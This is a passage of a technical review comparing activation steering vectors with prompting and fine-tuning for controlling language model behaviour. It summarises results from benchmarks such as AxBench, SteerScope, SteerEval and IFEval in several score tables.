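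The main argument against vectors is that developers train chat models to follow instructions but not to handle altered hidden states. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call one form of steering "an exercise in controlled damage". An instruction also needs no examples or access to the model's internals. Fine-tuning needs both, plus a training run for each behaviour, but the finished model generates text without any intervention.

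### AxBench

AxBench compares added vectors, prompts and fine-tuning on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are short descriptions that a language model wrote for features of sparse autoencoders. The fine-tuning methods used only the 72 positive examples out of the 144 for each concept. For prompting, a language model turned each description into an instruction, which came before the user's request.

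These are the overall scores (the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency, with a maximum of 2), averaged over the two layers in each model:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |
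| LAT | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| PCA | 0.10 | 0.12 |

In AxBench, prompting ranked first overall and fine-tuning second, although LoReFT matched prompting in the smaller model. LoReFT counts as fine-tuning here, but it trains small edits to the hidden states and leaves the weights unchanged. ReFT-r1 trains a single vector. AxBench probably understates what fine-tuning can do with more data, because it used only 72 examples per concept and limited full fine-tuning to 20 concepts.

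DiffMean's score of 0.24 means at least three quarters of its responses scored 0, because they lacked the concept, ignored the request or weren't fluent. Its score didn't improve with the larger model, while prompting's rose by half.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the DiffMean vectors detected concepts well. They ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a prompted language model did. Linear probes, which are trained classifiers, detected concepts equally well but scored only 0.098 at steering. So a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept and still steer the model poorly when added to its hidden states. When Park and colleagues set out the linear representation hypothesis, they treated detection and steering as separate claims, and AxBench shows why that distinction matters.

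### How close are these methods to the originals?

AxBench includes neither activation addition nor the in-context vector in its original form. Its closest method to activation addition is DiffMean, which averages over 144 texts and so should produce a cleaner vector than "Love" minus "Hate". Two other differences should work against DiffMean. It adds the vector at every token, and it uses layers that Wu and colleagues fixed in advance because sparse autoencoders were available for them, while Turner and colleagues searched for a good layer.

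The choice of hidden states may also matter. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors made from a prompt alone, an answer alone, and a prompt with its answer, taken either from the last token or as an average over the text. AxBench uses one of these combinations, the average over all tokens of a prompt and its answer.

The two methods based on principal components resemble the in-context vector less. AxBench's PCA subtracts the mean from the hidden states of the positive examples and finds the direction in which they vary most. Subtracting the mean removes what the positive examples share, whereas the in-context vector is computed from the differences between paired texts without subtracting the mean difference.

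LAT (linear artificial tomography) does start from differences. It pools the hidden states from the positive and negative examples, pairs them at random, scales each pair's difference to length 1, and takes the first principal component. If there are equally many positive and negative states, about half of the pairs come from the same side, and their differences are noise because they don't consistently reflect the concept. In the other half, the positive state comes first as often as second, so the concept's direction appears with both signs and centring does little harm. An in-context vector made from well-matched pairs avoids the noise from same-side pairs and is added to every layer, so the low scores of PCA and LAT are weak evidence about how well it would perform.

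### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders did poorly in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen argue that many of the autoencoders' features were mislabelled. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually represents sport in general, strengthening it will look like a failure to steer towards baseball.

They made new labels from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens that activated it and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They kept the 50 best matches per forum, after removing rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output. Then they steered Gemma 2 9B by fixing each chosen feature at a high value.

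With labels from several of the forums, steering scored roughly 0.6 instead of less than 0.2. That is about the same as LoRA's score in AxBench and well above DiffMean's. The paper's full title says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that the autoencoders still did worse than prompting.

The comparison with LoRA also unfairly favors the features, because LoRA's score comes from the original AxBench concepts, while the features were tested on simpler Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball". Prompting scored higher on these tags too, and LoRA might have done the same if anyone had retrained it on them. Choosing a separate strength for each feature probably explains little of the gain, since AxBench had already done this for each concept.

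The reply does show that bad labels can make a steering method look much weaker than it is. Jørgensen and Hansen also found responses that fully matched the label but received a concept score of 0 from the judge. Bad labels are less of a problem for DiffMean, because its vectors come from texts written to contain the concept.

### Counting more of the side effects

SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, repeats the comparison with 23 methods and 15 metrics. Besides the target effect and the eleven side effects, the metrics cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training examples. SteerScope uses AxBench's concepts but improves the data by having the same model write both responses in each pair to the same instruction.

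In both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, no activation steering method had a stronger target effect than prompting without also having larger side effects on average. This result doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven side effects equally. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights, and in at least 99.8% of them no other method or setting beat prompting on both the target effect and the side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few side effects, this fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A user who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a vector that does better than prompting.

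Vectors may still be useful when a user wants a concept expressed very strongly. Some learned methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, and a user might accept their greater drawbacks.

The following changes are for English requests, with 50 concepts, each method at its best overall strength, and every score on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Model | Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
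|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
| 2B | LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.798 |
| 2B | DiffMean | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.219 |
| 2B | PCA | 0.244 | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 |
| 9B | Prompting | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| 9B | LoRA | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 | 0.690 |
| 9B | DiffMean | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 | 0.346 |
| 9B | PCA | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.174 | 0.096 |

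In the smaller model, DiffMean increased expression of the concept a third as much as prompting did and reduced fluency almost 19 times as much. LoRA expressed the concept a little more strongly than prompting did, but its answers followed the request less closely.

Methods that compute their vectors without optimisation generally had worse trade-offs than those that learn them. Yang and colleagues suggest that gradient training corrects a vector according to its effect on the output, while subtracting averages doesn't take that effect into account. This fits the AxBench finding that good detectors can be poor steering vectors. A more complicated method doesn't necessarily help. AUSteer outperformed other methods in Feng and colleagues' own experiments, but here it left the overall score slightly below the unsteered model's.

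SteerScope's choice of layer probably puts DiffMean at a disadvantage in the smaller model. SteerScope steers both models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way up the smaller model and 48% of the way up the larger one. In AxBench, DiffMean scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20. Even at layer 10, it scored less than half as high as prompting, so a better layer would only narrow the gap.

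The concepts favour prompting in a more fundamental way, because each begins as a description in words, which is used both to write the prompt and to judge the output. Neither benchmark includes a property that people can recognise in examples but can't describe, such as the feel of a particular author's prose, though a vector made from examples should have its best chance against prompting on such properties.

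The judge's reliability is a smaller concern. In a check on AxBench's ratings, five people each scored 30 steered texts. Their scores correlated with the judge's about as well as with each other's (0.58 and 0.57). The ratings are too noisy to separate methods with similar scores, but that noise is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between DiffMean and prompting.

### Other languages and few examples

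SteerScope's vectors come from English examples, and Yang and colleagues also tested them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They divided the average gain in overall score in these languages by the gain in English:

| Method | Share of the English gain kept, 2B | Share kept, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 100% | 95% |
| LoRA | 92% | 94% |
| DiffMean | 46% | 88% |

DiffMean transferred to other languages fairly well in the larger model and badly in the smaller one. In the smaller model, the gain in concept was about the same in the other languages (0.309) as in English (0.314), but the loss of fluency rose from 0.260 to 0.578 and the loss of relevance from 0.265 to 0.606. One possible reason is that small models write the other languages less reliably to begin with, so the same disturbance does more damage.

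DiffMean's other strength is that it needs little data. In the larger model, it reached a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while LoRA needed many more. An average has no settings to fit, so it can't overfit in the way that a trained method can. With 24 labelled texts per concept, these were the gains in overall score:

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, which uses no examples | 0.785 | 1.062 |
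| LoReFT | 0.534 | 0.587 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.095 |
| DiffMean | 0.027 | 0.209 |

DiffMean beat LoRA in the larger model but had almost no effect in the smaller one. In the smaller model, the gain for a single concept typically varied by 0.039 depending on which 24 texts were used to make the vector, which is more than the average gain. Reaching most of the full effect with few examples is also less useful when that effect is small. Someone with few examples and a concept that can be described in a sentence would do better to put that sentence in a prompt.

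### Broad traits and exact words

Vectors come much closer to matching prompts when the target is broad. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that sets targets at three levels of detail. A broad target might be enthusiasm. The next level specifies how to express it, for example with celebratory emphasis, and the last requires a particular word, such as "hooray". The tests cover personality, sentiment and features of language, with eight concepts at each level in each area.

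The scores below are averages over the three areas and over Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They use the same kind of harmonic mean as AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three demonstrations | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
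| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

On broad targets, DiffMean nearly matched the plain prompt, and in Gemma it did slightly better on personality and features of language. These results look far better than those from AxBench, even though the two benchmarks share one model. SteerEval's tasks are easier in one respect, because its questions come from the same area as the target and even an unsteered model sometimes expresses it. In AxBench, a model might have to explain natural selection while mixing in an unrelated concept.

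When the target was an exact word, DiffMean did barely better than no steering. Increasing the strength often made the rest of the answer worse while the concept score stayed low. A vector applied equally at every token may make "hooray" more likely everywhere without making it the most likely next word anywhere. With an instruction, the model can use the word where it fits in the sentence.

Prompts with demonstrations did better than the plain prompt at all three levels. For broad targets, a few demonstrations produced most of the benefit. For exact wording, adding more (up to 16) usually helped less and could even hurt. The in-context vector is meant to replace demonstrations, but SteerEval doesn't test it, and the PCA method in SteerEval did much worse than DiffMean.

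The kind of behaviour matters too. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors and a prompted Llama 3.1 8B received these average scores for how well they displayed a trait or character:

| Target | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

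Vectors were slightly ahead on general dispositions and far behind on characters that require specific knowledge. This agrees with Goedecke's argument that a few thousand fixed numbers can't hold much detail. The name "Marie Curie" in a prompt lets the model retrieve the information about her that each sentence requires, while a constant vector has to encode all of that information at once.

### Teaching a vector to imitate a prompt

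Heyman and Vandeputte studied how prompting changes hidden states and whether a vector could copy the effect. They had a model answer with an extra instruction in the prompt, then had it process the same answer without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of hidden states is the shift the instruction caused at each token. When they instructed the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to be sycophantic, the shift was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas DiffMean adds the same amount at every token.

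Their method, called prompt steering replacement (PSR), keeps one direction v per layer but calculates a separate strength for each token from its hidden state:

h′ = h + c·λ(h)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The vector w and the number b determine which tokens to steer. Suppose w = (0, 1) and b = −1. The state (1, 3) gives λ = 2, so the method adds 2c·v. The state (1, 0.5) gives −0.5, which the method replaces with 0, so the state doesn't change. Gradient descent finds v, w and b by making the steered states as similar as possible to the prompted ones.

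Heyman and Vandeputte also trained constant vectors in this way, which helps to show what DiffMean lacks. The AxBench scores below are for layer 20 only. The trait scores are averages for evil, sycophancy and hallucination out of 100, with each vector's strength set so that its text is as coherent as the prompted text:

| Method | AxBench, Gemma 2B | AxBench, Gemma 9B | Traits, Llama 3B | Traits, Llama 8B | Traits, Qwen 7B |
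|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR beat prompting in all five columns. I was more surprised by how well the constant vectors did. When added at every layer, they beat prompting in three columns and came close in the other two, even though they ignore the differences between tokens. The later layers seem to redistribute their effect to the tokens where it belongs. So DiffMean's deficit comes mostly from the values in its vector and from steering only one layer, and less from using the same strength at every token.

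This is encouraging for steering every layer, as the in-context vector method does, but it doesn't show that the method's training-free recipe works, because all the successful vectors were trained by gradient descent.

PSR also depends on the prompts it outperforms. For the trait tests, the researchers generated responses with an instruction and discarded those that were incoherent or lacked the trait, so PSR learned only from responses where prompting had worked. In AxBench, a stronger model wrote the training responses, which may have given the vectors an advantage over a prompted Gemma. PSR scored higher there because it expressed the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant. In SteerScope's tests, PSR also raised the concept score, by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, but worsened the eleven side effects by an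 average of 11 to 12% of their ranges.

### When the model doesn't follow the prompt

Vectors seem most useful where a model understands an instruction but follows it unreliably. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this with IFEval's formatting instructions, such as dividing an answer into sections, for which a program can check the result. They compared an instruction in the prompt with an earlier training-free method, which adds a difference in means and adjusts its strength at each token. They also combined each vector with the instruction. The percentages show how often the answer had the right format:

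| Model | Prompt only | Difference in means only | Prompt and difference in means | Prompt and PSR, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5% | 29.0% | 81.7% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 39.1% | 79.0% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 19.8% | 62.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 30.8% | 88.7% | 93.1% |

The training-free vector alone did much worse than the prompt. Adding it to the prompt improved the results in every model, by 12 percentage points in the smaller Gemma and by less than 1 in Mistral. The combination also worked well in the summaries and the climate questions. A single direction couldn't copy the effect of some formatting instructions, so the PSR version here learned to make correctly formatted answers more probable instead of matching the prompted states.

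The improvement came with a loss of coherence in some models. With the difference in means, coherence fell from 84.6 to 79.3 out of 100 in Phi-3 mini and from 88.6 to 84.0 in the smaller Gemma, but hardly changed in the larger Gemma. Part of the vector's weakness when used alone is also unavoidable, because some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, that one vector per type of instruction can't specify.

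These are gains in reliability on tasks the models already managed more than half the time with a prompt. None of these benchmarks tests Turner and colleagues' stronger idea, that a vector can combine abilities in a way no prompt does. Such a test would have to start from a behaviour that no prompt had produced, even after a serious search.
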